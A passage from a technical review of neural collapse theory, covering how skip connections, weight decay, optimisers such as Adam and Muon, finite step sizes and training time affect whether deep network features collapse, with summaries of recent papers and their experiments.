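All of these models pass features through plain layers, one after another. Most modern networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) found that when such networks are trained with a penalty on the weights, the global optima get closer to collapse as depth increases, the opposite of what happens in the plain models.

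With a skip connection, a layer needs only a small weight to make a small change. Suppose a chain of 100 layers has to multiply a number by about 7.2. In a plain chain, each layer multiplies by 1.02, and the squared weights add up to about 104. With skip connections, each layer computes x + 0.02x, so its weight is 0.02 and the squared weights add up to 0.04. If the network spreads the same overall change over L layers, the total with skip connections shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

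In a very deep residual network, the penalty on all the layers before the last can become negligible, even when those layers move the features almost anywhere. Only the last layer's penalty then remains. LayerNorm, a normalisation step, fixes the length of every feature vector, so the remaining problem is a version of the shallow unconstrained features model, whose global optima are collapsed. Súkeník and colleagues proved this for cross-entropy and squared loss, for training data without duplicate inputs. They also estimated that the distance from collapse at the optimum shrinks roughly like 1/√L, where L is the depth.

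The proof starts from real inputs, so it also justifies the free features of the shallow model for these architectures, but only when the networks are extremely deep. The construction assigns each training example its own group of blocks, which would mean at least 50,000 blocks for CIFAR-10. The result holds with a constant penalty if each block has one linear layer. With two linear layers per block, a common design, the penalty on the earlier layers has to shrink as the network gets deeper. Otherwise, there are datasets on which the optimum never approaches collapse.

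Súkeník and colleagues trained residual networks and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR10 and the IMDB film reviews to see whether gradient descent follows the optimum at ordinary depths. All three collapse measures improved with depth. Training was unstable in the language experiments, so they reported only the runs that converged.

### What skip connections may explain

Skip connections could partly explain why the 2020 experiments, unlike the deep linear model, showed no sign of low-rank alternatives. ResNet and DenseNet have these connections, which bypass layers, and VGG doesn't. Garrod and colleagues point out that VGG showed the weakest convergence to collapse of the three. In the deep model with skip connections, a layer whose weights are all zero passes its features on unchanged. The extra layers then don't reduce the norm of the logits, so collapse is no longer at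 a disadvantage to low-rank solutions.

*Transforming Rank* (2026) describes a related effect in which gradients lose rank as they pass through fully connected layers, and the identity path of a skip connection restores it. The paper does not test whether the features collapse.

The theorem about residual networks compares penalised optima and doesn't cover the path of gradient descent or training without a penalty. The trajectory results cover only plain linear layers. Garrod and colleagues leave the role of skip connections to future work. A direct test would train the same deep stack with and without skip connections, from the same starting weights and with no weight decay, and compare the ranks of the logits. The ResNet-20 experiments come close to this test but are inconclusive, because the skip connections were all in the lower part of the network and the added layers that lost rank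 were plain ones.

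## Whether collapse needs weight decay

The 2020 experiments that established neural collapse all used weight decay, but most theorems about the training path leave it out. Gradient descent on cross-entropy may produce collapse by itself, or collapse in real networks may depend on weight decay, in which case training without it would stop well short of collapse.

### The case for cross-entropy alone

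Ji and colleagues argue that gradient descent and the loss function produce collapse without an explicit penalty. In the unconstrained features model, collapse has the largest margin for a given norm, and gradient flow without a penalty approaches KKT points of the margin problem. In this model, every arrangement other than collapse has some direction that lowers the loss. Garrod and colleagues also prove that, for a family of starting points, training without a penalty ends in collapse.

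Ji and colleagues also cite a result by Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora that SGD with weight decay is equivalent to SGD without it under an exponential learning rate. This equivalence, which would reduce weight decay to a change of step size, requires that scaling a layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged, as it does when normalisation follows the layer. The last layer doesn't meet this condition, because scaling its weights scales the logits, which changes how much each example contributes to the gradient.

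### How balanced layers force NC1

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) make the strongest theoretical case for weight decay in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*. They study networks that end in at least two linear layers, trained on real inputs with squared loss and weight decay on every layer. If W is the last weight matrix, V is the one before it, and G is the input to V, then the features are H = VG and the outputs are WH.

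NC1 follows from low training error and balance between the two matrices, WᵀW = VVᵀ:

1. If the training error is close to zero, two examples of the same class get almost the same output. The difference v between their features therefore satisfies Wv ≈ 0, so v is at right angles to every row of W.
2. Since H = VG, v is a combination of the columns of V.
3. Balance means that the columns of V and the rows of W span the same directions, so v is also a combination of the rows of W.
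4. The only vector that is both a combination of the rows of W and at right angles to all of them is zero, so v ≈ 0.

With 512 feature dimensions and ten classes, W has only ten rows, so features can scatter in at least 502 directions without changing any output. Balance removes this scatter. The theorem shows that, as long as the weights and features stay bounded, the NC1 measure goes to zero as the training error and the imbalance do.

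### What gradient descent with decay delivers

Without weight decay, gradient flow conserves the imbalance D = WᵀW − VVᵀ. Weight decay of strength λ adds −λW and −λV to the two flow equations, so dD/dt = −2λD and the imbalance shrinks exponentially to zero from any initialization. With a learning rate of 0.1, no momentum and λ = 0.0005, it halves about every 6,900 steps, or 18 epochs of CIFAR10 in batches of 128.

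Jacot and colleagues proved that gradient descent meets both conditions for NC1 in networks with a wide first layer. In the first phase, the loss falls exponentially to a level set by λ, which takes time of order log(1/λ). The proof uses a PL inequality that holds near the starting weights. In the second phase, the linear layers become balanced, reaching an imbalance of ε in time of order log(1/ε)/λ. The theorem covers the path of a deep network from its starting weights to NC1.

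The assumptions are strong, however. The first layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR10), and the widths must not increase after the second layer. The activation function must be smooth, with a slope that stays above a positive number, so a smoothed leaky ReLU qualifies but a ReLU does not. Making the second layer's weights small and the others large can satisfy the initial condition. The step size must be very small.

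### What the proof assumes for NC2 and NC3

NC2 and NC3 require W to be well conditioned, meaning that the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value (its condition number) is close to 1. The class means are then nearly perpendicular and equally long, and W lines up with them.

Adding balanced linear layers helps, because with L₂ linear layers the condition number of W is that of the whole linear part raised to the power 1/L₂. If the linear part's condition number is 100, W's is 10 with two linear layers, about 1.6 with ten and about 1.1 with fifty. This argument works only if the conditioning of the linear part doesn't get worse as layers are added. Jacot and colleagues show this in two cases, neither of which follows from training.

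The first case is a global minimum of the penalised loss if λ is small enough and the nonlinear layers can fit the labels by themselves. (The printed bound for W has the number of nonlinear layers in the exponent, but the paper's argument gives the number of linear layers.) Low-rank solutions can't be global minima here. The one-hot labels have K equal singular values, so under squared loss the outputs must have rank K to fit them.

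The second case is a solution that remains stable under a large learning rate. Gradient descent with step size η is stable only where the largest curvature of the loss is below 2/η. When the network nearly fits the data, this curvature is close to the norm of the neural tangent kernel, and badly conditioned layers add heavily to that norm. Bounded curvature therefore guarantees that the product of the layers from some depth onwards is well conditioned. But the NC1 theorem requires such small steps that 2/η is too large to be a useful bound on the curvature, so the two results don't combine into a proof of full collapse for a single training run.

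Jacot and colleagues trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR10 and fully connected networks on MNIST. Adding linear layers improved NC2 in the last layer but had little effect on NC1. Every run used weight decay, so the experiments don't test whether collapse requires it.

The mean-field theorem in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* also needs some form of regularisation to show that low loss and a nearly zero gradient imply low scatter. Under squared loss without a penalty, every exact fit has zero gradient, however scattered its features are.

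### Near-optimal networks with batch normalisation

Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, bound how far a network can be from collapse when its cross-entropy loss is close to the minimum. They first assume limits on the size of W and the average size of the features. For most classes, and most pairs of classes, the cosines are then close to their values at collapse. The error in these bounds grows exponentially with the product of the two limits.

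This exponential factor reflects how little the loss depends on shape when the weights are large. For four classes, let s again be the length of a weight vector times the length of a feature vector. At s = 1, the flat cross's loss is 0.044 higher than the tetrahedron's. At s = 10, the difference is 0.00009, so a network can be very close to the lowest loss and still have the wrong shape.

Their second theorem uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a fixed mean and variance over a batch and then multiplies it by a trainable scale. If batch normalisation comes directly before the last layer, weight decay on the scales limits the size of the features. Stronger decay gives a tighter guarantee of collapse for the same gap between the loss and its minimum. But the theorem assumes the network is near the optimum and doesn't show that training takes it there.

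In the experiments of Pan and Cao, networks with batch normalisation generally collapsed more as weight decay increased. Without batch normalisation, the effect was unstable or went the other way. The pattern did not hold for VGG networks on a small-image version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, where stronger decay made each class tighter but also raised the cosines between classes, which the theorem doesn't predict.

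### Thousands of runs with six optimisers

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest direct test, with 3,888 training runs of 200 epochs each, using ResNet9 and VGG9 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. They varied the learning rate, momentum and weight decay for six optimisers. About 2,500 runs reached at least 99% training accuracy.

SGD, Adam and Signum (which uses only the sign of each update) have coupled weight decay, which is added to the gradient before the optimiser processes it. Their counterparts SGDW, AdamW and SignumW have decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step. The table gives the final measures for a ResNet9 trained on FashionMNIST with the 2020 recipe. The row sum is the length of the vector obtained by adding up the rows of W.

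| Optimiser | Row sum | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

In each pair, the optimiser with coupled decay came closer to collapse on every measure. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW to Adam while keeping the total decay at 0.0005. The row sum, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, and validation accuracy hardly changed. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed the same difference between Adam and AdamW. Results for small vision transformers on CIFAR10 were less clear, because under both optimisers NC3 first fell and then rose as the decay increased.

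### Why only weight decay shrinks the row sum

At collapse, the rows of W are proportional to the centred class means, which add up to zero, so the sum of the rows must vanish relative to the size of W. Zhao and colleagues call the row-sum measure NC0 and use it because they can work out how it changes during training, which they cannot do for NC1 to NC3.

Under cross-entropy without weight decay, dW/dt = (Y − P)Hᵀ. Every column of Y − P sums to zero, so the rows of dW/dt sum to the zero vector. The sum of the rows of W therefore never changes, whatever the earlier layers do, and the same holds for SGD with momentum. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies W, and so the sum of its rows, by 1 − ηλ at each step of size η.

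This accounts for the SGDW row of the table almost exactly. With a starting learning rate of 0.0679 and two tenfold cuts, the step sizes over 200 epochs add up to about 2,330. Multiplying that by the weight decay of 0.0005 gives 1.17, so the row sum should be multiplied by e^(−1.17), a fall of 69%, and the measured fall was 68.9%.

Under SGD, the decay term also builds up in the momentum. With a momentum of 0.9, the row sum shrinks about ten times as fast, so it was predicted to shrink by a factor of more than 100,000. The measured factor was about 8,000, and rounding errors may explain the difference.

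In SGDW, momentum speeds up the gradient part of each update but not the decay, so a momentum of 0.9 makes the decay about ten times weaker relative to the gradient. Much of the gap between SGD and SGDW in the table therefore probably comes from this difference in effective decay strength. With the best settings for each, NC3 was 0.10 for SGDW and 0.13 for SGD.

### Why AdamW behaves differently

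Adaptive optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient, so its columns may no longer sum to zero. Zhao and colleagues analysed the simplest case, sign gradient descent, which corresponds to Adam without averaging. They fixed the features at a simplex ETF, started from W = 0 and trained only W.

Each column of the gradient then has one negative entry, for the correct class, and K − 1 positive ones. Taking signs replaces these with −1 and +1, so the column sums to K − 2 instead of zero. With ten classes, every step of size η therefore changes each column sum of W by −8η. Decoupled weight decay shrinks W in proportion to its current value, and W settles at (2I − J)/λ, where I is the identity matrix and J the all-ones matrix. Each column of this limit sums to −(K − 2)/λ, so the rows of W do not add up to zero when there are three or more classes.

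Coupled weight decay is added to the gradient before the sign is taken. The wrong-class entries have gradients K − 1 times smaller than the correct-class entry's gradient, so the decay term stops them first. The entries stop changing when the correct-class entry is K − 1 times as large in magnitude as each wrong-class entry, and the columns then add up to zero. The row sum first grows and then shrinks. It reaches zero only if the learning rate shrinks to zero, because a fixed step makes the entries oscillate around their resting points.

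The paper's summary table swaps these two results. It lists convergence to zero under decoupled decay and none under coupled decay, but the theorems, their proofs and the experiments all support the reverse. The main text also omits a factor of 1/K from the definition of the measure for decoupled decay, but this omission doesn't affect the conclusion.

The row sum shifts all K logits of an example equally, so it affects neither the predictions nor the gradient for the features. Subtracting the average row from (2I − J)/λ leaves an exact simplex ETF. So in this simplified setting, the classifier trained with decoupled decay fails NC3 only because its average row is nonzero.

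Part of AdamW's poor NC3 score in real networks may also come from the row sum. In its best run, AdamW had an NC1 of 0.01 and an NC2 of 0.14, the lowest NC2 of the four optimisers compared, but an NC3 of 0.49. Its features had collapsed as fully as SGD's. Measuring NC3 after subtracting the average row would show how much of the 0.49 comes from the row sum. The row sum can't fully explain the runs in the table, because AdamW also had a worse NC2 there, and NC2 depends only on the features.

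### Training without weight decay

Zhao and colleagues prove that collapse requires the row sum divided by the size of W to tend to zero. They present a stronger condition, that the row sum itself must reach zero, which their proof does not show and which would rule out collapse without weight decay. The two conditions are equivalent when decay keeps W bounded. Without decay, the row sum stays fixed while W grows without bound, so the ratio can still tend to zero. In the Hadamard theorem, the mode that adds the same amount to every logit also never changes, and the path still ends in collapse.

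The relative size shrinks very slowly, however, because the squared norm of W grows only like log t in the unconstrained features model. A random start puts about 1/K of W's squared norm in the average row, or 10% for ten classes. If W were otherwise perfectly aligned with the class means, that 10% alone would give an NC3 of about 0.32.

Zhao and colleagues tested the slow approach to collapse by training a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with SGD and no weight decay for up to 2,000 epochs. The network fitted all the training data within 40 epochs, but NC1, NC2 and NC3 never fell below about 0.2, 0.55 and 0.7, respectively. The best run with weight decay reached about 0.02, 0.2 and 0.13 in 200 epochs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that weight decay is essential in practical training, although they acknowledge that collapse without it remains possible in the limit.

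An NC3 of 0.7 means that about 43% of the squared norm of W is not aligned with the class means. The row sum accounts for at most about 10 of those 43 points, unless W has shrunk since the start of training. The rest is a mismatch between the classifier and the features.

Ji and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They trained ResNet18 and VGG13 on MNIST, KMNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay for about 500 epochs. Nearly all their measures of collapse fell, although in some runs the spread of the classifier's row lengths stayed flat at a low value. One measure was the average distance of a feature from its class mean divided by its average distance from the overall mean, which is 0 at full collapse. In their plots, this ratio ends between roughly 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the network and the dataset.

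Both groups therefore saw classifiers move towards collapse but remain far from it. Ji and colleagues had no matching runs with weight decay. Zhao and colleagues did, but they compared the best of many tuned runs with decay against a few runs without it. Their extra 1,800 epochs are also weak evidence about the limit. If the distance to collapse falls like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 reduces it by only about 17%.

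### Weight decay as a change of speed

Weight decay can make collapse much faster without changing which arrangement training reaches. For example, suppose the arms of the flat cross in the unconstrained features model tilt by 0.1, and both W and H have a penalty of strength λ. The arms stop growing when the push from the data, 2(p_near + p_opp), equals λ. The tilt then grows at the rate 4p_near − λ, which is close to λ because p_opp is tiny.

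With weight decay of λ = 0.0005, the tilt grows by a factor of e about every 2,000 units of time, so the arms can form a tetrahedron within roughly 10,000 units. Without weight decay, the same change takes more than 10²⁰⁰ units, because the logits keep growing and the error signal fades.

Weight decay also makes scatter at right angles to all the rows of W shrink like e^(−λt). Without weight decay, that scatter stays constant.

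Whether collapse needs weight decay also depends on the loss function. Under squared loss, imbalance and scatter left over from initialization are permanent unless weight decay removes them or training starts near zero, whereas under cross-entropy they keep shrinking in relative terms. Jacot and colleagues proved their theorem for squared loss, while Ji and colleagues analysed cross-entropy, so the two results don't contradict each other.

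### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train the same network with cross-entropy from the same starting weights at several decay strengths λ, including zero. Each run with decay would have a training time proportional to 1/λ. Zhao and colleagues gave most of their runs 200 epochs whatever the decay, so their runs with weak decay were shorter relative to 1/λ. If decay only sets the speed of collapse, then after the network fits the data, the collapse measures from the runs with decay should roughly coincide when plotted against λ times the sum of the step sizes.

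The run without weight decay would need steps that grow as the loss falls, as in the accelerated simulations of Garrod and colleagues, so that its margins keep growing fast enough to be useful. If cross-entropy alone is enough for collapse, the collapse measures in this run should keep falling as the margins grow. If weight decay is needed to produce the collapsed geometry, they should level off at values that depend on the starting weights. NC3 should be measured after subtracting the average row of W, because training without weight decay never removes the row sum.

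A further run could apply weight decay only to the last two linear layers. This is enough to balance them, so if balance produces NC1, the features should still collapse as long as the weights in the other layers stay bounded.

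## Finite steps, adaptive optimisers and limited training time

Most of the theorems so far assume gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, uses every training example at every moment and never stops. Real training takes finite steps on random batches, often rescales the gradient, and ends after a fixed number of epochs. Much of the margin theory still holds under these changes, but little of it is about collapse itself.

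### Gradient descent with finite steps

Lyu and Li proved a version of their KKT theorem for ordinary gradient descent. The network's outputs must be twice continuously differentiable in the weights. This excludes ReLU networks but not the unconstrained features model, whose logits are products of W and H. The step sizes must add up to infinity, and each one can be at most a constant times

1/(𝓛·(log 1/𝓛)^(3−2/L)),

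where 𝓛 is the current loss and L the order of homogeneity. A small enough constant step size qualifies. The bound rises as the loss falls, because the loss surface flattens at roughly the same rate. For L = 2, a fall in the loss from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ raises the bound about 250-fold.

Lyu and Li used this to train a small convolutional network on MNIST, raising the learning rate as the loss fell. After 10,000 epochs the normalised margin was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate.

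Finite steps break the conservation law for balancedness, but only slightly. In the unconstrained features model, a step of size η changes WᵀW − HHᵀ by

η²(HEᵀEHᵀ − WᵀEEᵀW), with E = Y − P.

This change is at most η² times the squared length of the gradient. If every step lowers the loss by at least half of η times that squared length, as small steps do, the changes over the whole run add up to at most 2η times the initial loss. With η = 0.01 and four classes starting at a loss of 5.55, this bound is about 0.11.

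The saddles also remain with finite steps. Gradient descent started from the flat cross stays in its plane at any step size, because every update is still a combination of vectors in that plane.

### Steps that overshoot

With larger steps, the loss can rise before it falls. For example, a linear classifier might have two training examples whose inputs, multiplied by their labels ±1, are (1, 4) and (1, −4). The widest-margin direction is (1, 0). Gradient descent starts at w = (0, 0.01) and minimises the summed logistic loss with a step size of 1. The examples push the second weight in opposite directions, and each step overshoots. The loss starts at 1.39, drops to 0.64, climbs to 6.9 at the fourth step and falls below 0.005 at the ninth. Both examples push the first weight up throughout, and as it grows the loss surface flattens until a step size of 1 is no longer too large. By the ninth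 step w is about (6.9, 0.4), close to the widest-margin direction.

Gradient descent with large steps still approaches the widest margin for linear classifiers, with the gap shrinking like 1/log t. This is a 2024 result by Jingfeng Wu and coauthors, cited in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025). For networks, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends its KKT theorem to arbitrarily large steps under extra conditions, but it starts from a point where the loss is already small. Neither result is about feature collapse. The large-learning-rate argument of Jacot and colleagues is, but it describes solutions at which training is stable, not the oscillation on the way to them.

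### Random batches

Lyu and Li cite a proof by Nacson and coauthors that SGD also finds the widest margin for linear classifiers. Once the model fits every example, the gradient of every batch shrinks with the loss, so the noise from sampling batches fades as training continues.

Ji and colleagues suggested that randomness in training could rule out saddles such as the flat cross. In the unconstrained features model, batch noise alone can't move a path that starts exactly in the cross out of its plane, because each batch gradient is a combination of features and weight vectors that lie in that plane. If the cross has a slight tilt, the batch noise along the tilt is proportional to the tilt. Noise that doesn't come from the data, such as a small random number added to every weight, would move the path off the plane, but the path would still need the very long times calculated earlier to reach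 a tetrahedron.

### The update rule selects the margin

Steepest descent takes the step of size 1 that lowers the loss fastest, so the step depends on how size is measured. If size is the square root of the sum of squares (the Frobenius norm, for a matrix), this is gradient descent with the gradient rescaled to length 1. If size is the largest absolute entry (the max-norm), every entry moves by the same amount and only the signs of the gradient matter, as in sign descent. If size is the largest singular value (the spectral norm), the update keeps the gradient's modes and sets all their singular values to 1, which is spectral descent. Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models, approximates this update for each weight matrix after averaging the gradient over recent steps.

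Fan and colleagues proved that each method maximises the margin relative to its own measure of the size of W, for linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy on fixed features with any number of classes. Sign descent and Adam (without the small stability constant in its denominator) approach the widest margin relative to the largest entry of W, and spectral descent approaches the widest margin relative to its largest singular value. The gap to the widest margin shrinks roughly like 1/√t for sign and spectral descent and like t^(−1/3) for Adam. These methods are faster than gradient descent because their steps don't shrink with the gradient. Since the features are fixed, the theorem can be relevant only to NC3, the alignment of the classifier.

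*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the result to networks whose features also change. For Muon, the relevant size is the largest singular value in any weight matrix. The proof assumes two classes, continuous time, a decaying learning rate, and weights whose direction converges with a positive margin. The limiting direction is then a KKT point of the corresponding margin problem. The proof covers ReLU networks only if the normalised gradients also converge.

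Gronich and Vardi tested the theory by training two-layer networks to label 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd. Gradient descent with a normalised gradient reached the widest margin in the ordinary norm, Muon in the spectral norm, and Signum and Adam in the max-norm. The pattern also held for ReLU networks. They also cite work showing that processing examples in batches in a fixed order can change which solution Adam tends towards.

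### When the simplex ETF still has the widest margin

The bound of Ji and colleagues shows that, with balanced classes, collapse is the only optimum for the ordinary norm. The same adding-up argument works for the other two norms in the unconstrained features model.

In the spectral norm case, there is one example per class and no singular value of W or H is above 1. The K(K − 1) gaps between correct and wrong logits add up to K times the trace of S·WH. Since S has K − 1 singular values equal to 1, that trace is at most K − 1, so the margin, which is the smallest of these gaps, is at most 1. If the margin equals 1, then WH must equal S, apart from a constant added to every logit. The centred class means then form a simplex ETF, and W lines up with them once its average row is subtracted.

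With n examples per class, the widest margin is 1/√n, and NC2 and NC3 still hold in this form, but NC1 no longer follows. The spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value, so scatter within a class doesn't reduce the margin if it is at right angles to the classifier and no larger than the singular values already in use. With ten classes in 512 dimensions, the class means use nine directions and leave 503 for scatter, so the within-class scatter could be 56 times the between-class scatter without reducing the margin. The margin theory for Muon therefore doesn't explain why features of the same class would bunch together.

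If every entry of W and H must lie between −1 and 1, as under a max-norm constraint, then adding up the gaps shows that the margin is at most dK/(K − 1) for an even number of classes. Reaching this bound requires that every entry is ±1, that each coordinate splits the classes into equal halves, and that any two classes differ in the same number of coordinates. The result is a simplex ETF with a special orientation. Every feature equals its class's weight vector, so NC1 holds. For example, the four-class tetrahedron whose corners have entries of ±1 has a margin of 4.

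Such an arrangement doesn't always exist. For ten classes in 512 dimensions, any two weight vectors would need the inner product −512/9, which is not a whole number. The optimum may then have a different shape. For three classes in a plane, the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), with equal features, have a margin of 2. An equilateral triangle reaches at most about 1.86, under any rotation and any common offset to its weight vectors. The better arrangement has angles of about 113, 124 and 124 degrees between its centred class means, so it is close to a simplex ETF but is not one.

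These are optima, but the theorem of Gronich and Vardi guarantees only KKT points, and only for two classes. We don't know whether Adam, Muon or gradient descent reaches the optimum with more than two classes.

### How Muon changes the path

For Hadamard starts, though, the path under idealised Muon is much simpler than under gradient flow. Let αᵢ be the size of mode i in both W and H. The gradient has the same modes, all with positive size except the constant one, and Muon without averaging over past steps sets these positive sizes to 1. The corresponding αᵢ then all grow at the same constant rate, so their differences stay fixed and their relative differences shrink like 1/t. The path ends in collapse if all the modes start with positive size.

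This removes the long wait near a saddle. In the earlier example with a lagging mode, the logit modes started at 1, 10⁻⁶ and 1, and under gradient flow the small one needed a time with more than 860,000 digits to catch up. The corresponding αᵢ start at 1, 0.001 and 1. After 1,000 steps of size 0.01 they are 11, 10.001 and 11, and the smallest logit mode is 83% of the size of the others.

Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length also helps, although it leaves the path unchanged. The cross with a tilt of 0.1 at a margin of 5 has to travel a distance of about 50 to become a tetrahedron, which takes roughly 5,000 steps of length 0.01. By then the margin is about 500 and the wrong-class probabilities are around 10⁻²¹⁷, far too small to represent in the 32-bit numbers that most training uses.

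Practical implementations don't set the singular values exactly to 1. Muon divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant ε (10⁻⁷ by default) and then applies a fixed polynomial five times. Each application multiplies a small singular value by at most 3.4445, so all five multiply it by at most about 485. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the update is 485/ε times the gradient, which is gradient descent with a very large learning rate.

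Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that for linear classifiers with two classes, this version of Muon ends at the widest margin in the ordinary norm, not the spectral one. Letting the number of polynomial steps grow like log t can recover the spectral margin. Removing ε isn't enough, since with a fixed number of steps training can then end at neither margin. The theorem also requires tiny learning rates. With logistic loss, no momentum and inputs of length 1, the default settings cap the learning rate at 4ε/485, about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so ordinary training may never get close to the endpoint the theorem describes.

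Adam has a similar constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, Adam first moved towards the max-norm margin, then shifted towards the ordinary one when the gradients became small relative to the constant. They consider the training time needed for this shift unrealistically long at the usual setting.

### Biases, skip connections and normalisation

The KKT theorem of Lyu and Li requires a homogeneous network, and biases and skip connections violate this. Cai and colleagues replaced the requirement with near-homogeneity, meaning that the network's deviation from a homogeneous network of order M grows more slowly than the Mth power of the weights' norm. This covers residual networks and many smooth activation functions. They proved that the norm grows without bound and that the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the margin problem for the highest-order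 part of the network.

In an unconstrained features model with one output w·h + b, the product w·h has order 2 in the parameters and the bias b has order 1. The bias therefore drops out of the margin problem and doesn't change the possible endpoints.

The bias makes the condition on the loss stricter. With n examples, a homogeneous network needs an average exponential loss below 1/n, while a network with the bias needs one below exp(−‖θ‖)/n, where ‖θ‖ is the size of all the weights together. For one example in each of two classes, arranged to give the widest margin, the margin must exceed about 4.1 with the bias and 0.69 without it. The theorem covers two classes and exponential loss. A KKT point can still be a saddle.

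With normalisation layers, the margin problem of finding the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1 has no solution. Scaling the weights of the layer before a normalisation layer leaves the output unchanged, so shrinking those weights towards zero never changes the margin, but the network is undefined at zero. The KKT conditions therefore can't describe the limit. This matters for collapse because standard ResNets contain normalisation layers.

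### How long collapse takes

Measurements at the end of ordinary runs show that features bunch together much sooner than the angles settle. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units for 300 epochs, using squared loss, SGD with momentum and a weight decay of 0.00001. The table gives their measurements from the last hidden layer at the start and end of training, averaged over ten runs.

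| Dataset | NC1, start | NC1, end | NC2, start | NC2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 1.27 | 0.19 |

NC1 fell by a factor of at least 300 on every dataset, but NC2 fell by a factor of less than 7. These networks clustered each class's features tightly, but the class means were only roughly equally spaced, since NC2 was still well above zero.

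Rupa proposed the average length of the feature vectors as a marker of when collapse begins. After 200 epochs of cross-entropy, Rupa switched to squared loss with weight decay and recorded the feature length at the first epoch when NC1 fell below a cutoff, usually 0.01. In 12 runs of a network with five hidden layers on MNIST, this length averaged 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The epoch of collapse ranged from about 290 to 380 as weight decay varied between 0.00001 and 0.0001, but the length hardly changed.

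This threshold can't predict collapse, because collapse is part of its definition. It also depends on the cutoff for collapse. With the looser cutoff of 0.05, which Rupa used for some networks, the average threshold for ReLU networks rises to 1.81 and the standard deviation to 0.59. Rupa reports that the length always crossed the threshold before collapse, by 75 epochs on average. But if the length fell steadily, each run would reach its own threshold exactly at collapse. The length can therefore cross early only because it dips and recovers, or because the threshold is an average over several runs.

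In a clearer test, Rupa took networks at the end of the cross-entropy phase, multiplied the last hidden layer's weights by 0.3 or 3, and continued training. The average length at collapse was again between 1.05 and 1.10 in each group, and the timing changed by only about 30 epochs. Rupa concludes that the length marks collapse but does not cause it. Squared loss explains the similar lengths well because it sets a finite target for the logits. The unconstrained features model predicts a length of about 0.95 for ten classes if the weight vectors and features are equally long.

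Four other combinations of network and dataset gave values between 0.90 and 1.68, but a ResNet-20 on MNIST gave 5.87. Rupa attributes this outlier to the architecture, but it could also come from the loss. The ResNet-20 runs collapsed at epoch 110, counted from the start of training, so they would still have been in the cross-entropy phase, when no target fixes the feature length. In Rupa's 600-epoch run with cross-entropy alone, the feature length stayed between 11 and 25.

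### Structure that appears before collapse

Language models may be more useful at an intermediate stage of training than in the state that training approaches. Each possible next word is a class, and a long context almost never appears twice in the training text, so each context has a single correct label, as in image classification. Full collapse would place contexts with different next words equally far apart, regardless of meaning, but language models do represent similarities in meaning.

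Yize Zhao (not the Zhao of the optimiser study), Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this conflict in *Structure Before Collapse*, using small transformers trained on three artificial languages. In the simplest language, each context contains a colour word, a shape word and a unique identifying number. Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, such as "red circle", and there are 800 contexts in all. The labels do not show that a red circle and a red square have anything in common.

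They compared the inner products between features with two ideal patterns. One counts how many attributes two contexts share, and the other, based on collapse, depends only on whether their labels match. By epoch 30 the inner products in the largest model closely followed the shared-attribute pattern, and the correlation was close to 1 for some models. By epoch 10,000 the features had moved towards the collapsed pattern. Larger models showed both stages more clearly, so the early structure doesn't come from a lack of capacity.

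A small calculation suggests why the shared structure comes first. Suppose the feature of a context is the sum of one vector per word, each starting near zero, and the eight output vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. In the first step, each word's vector moves towards the output vectors of all the contexts that contain it. Each colour word appears in about 133 contexts and each shape word in about 67, but each identifying number appears in only one, so its vector grows about 50 times more slowly. After this step, each feature is almost entirely the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The cosine between two labels is 0.43 if they share a colour, −0.14 if they share a shape and −0.71 if they share neither, whereas collapse requires −0.14 for every pair.

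Sums of colour and shape vectors span only four dimensions after centring, but a simplex ETF for eight classes needs seven. In this model, the missing dimensions can come only from the identifying numbers, which are learned slowly. Zhao and colleagues analysed a similar model that rescales each feature to length 1. They proved that the first step of gradient descent moves the features towards the shared attributes, and that the features are collapsed at any global minimum. The second result assumes that training reaches a global minimum. Without the rescaling, the model keeps the semantic geometry even in the limit instead of collapsing.

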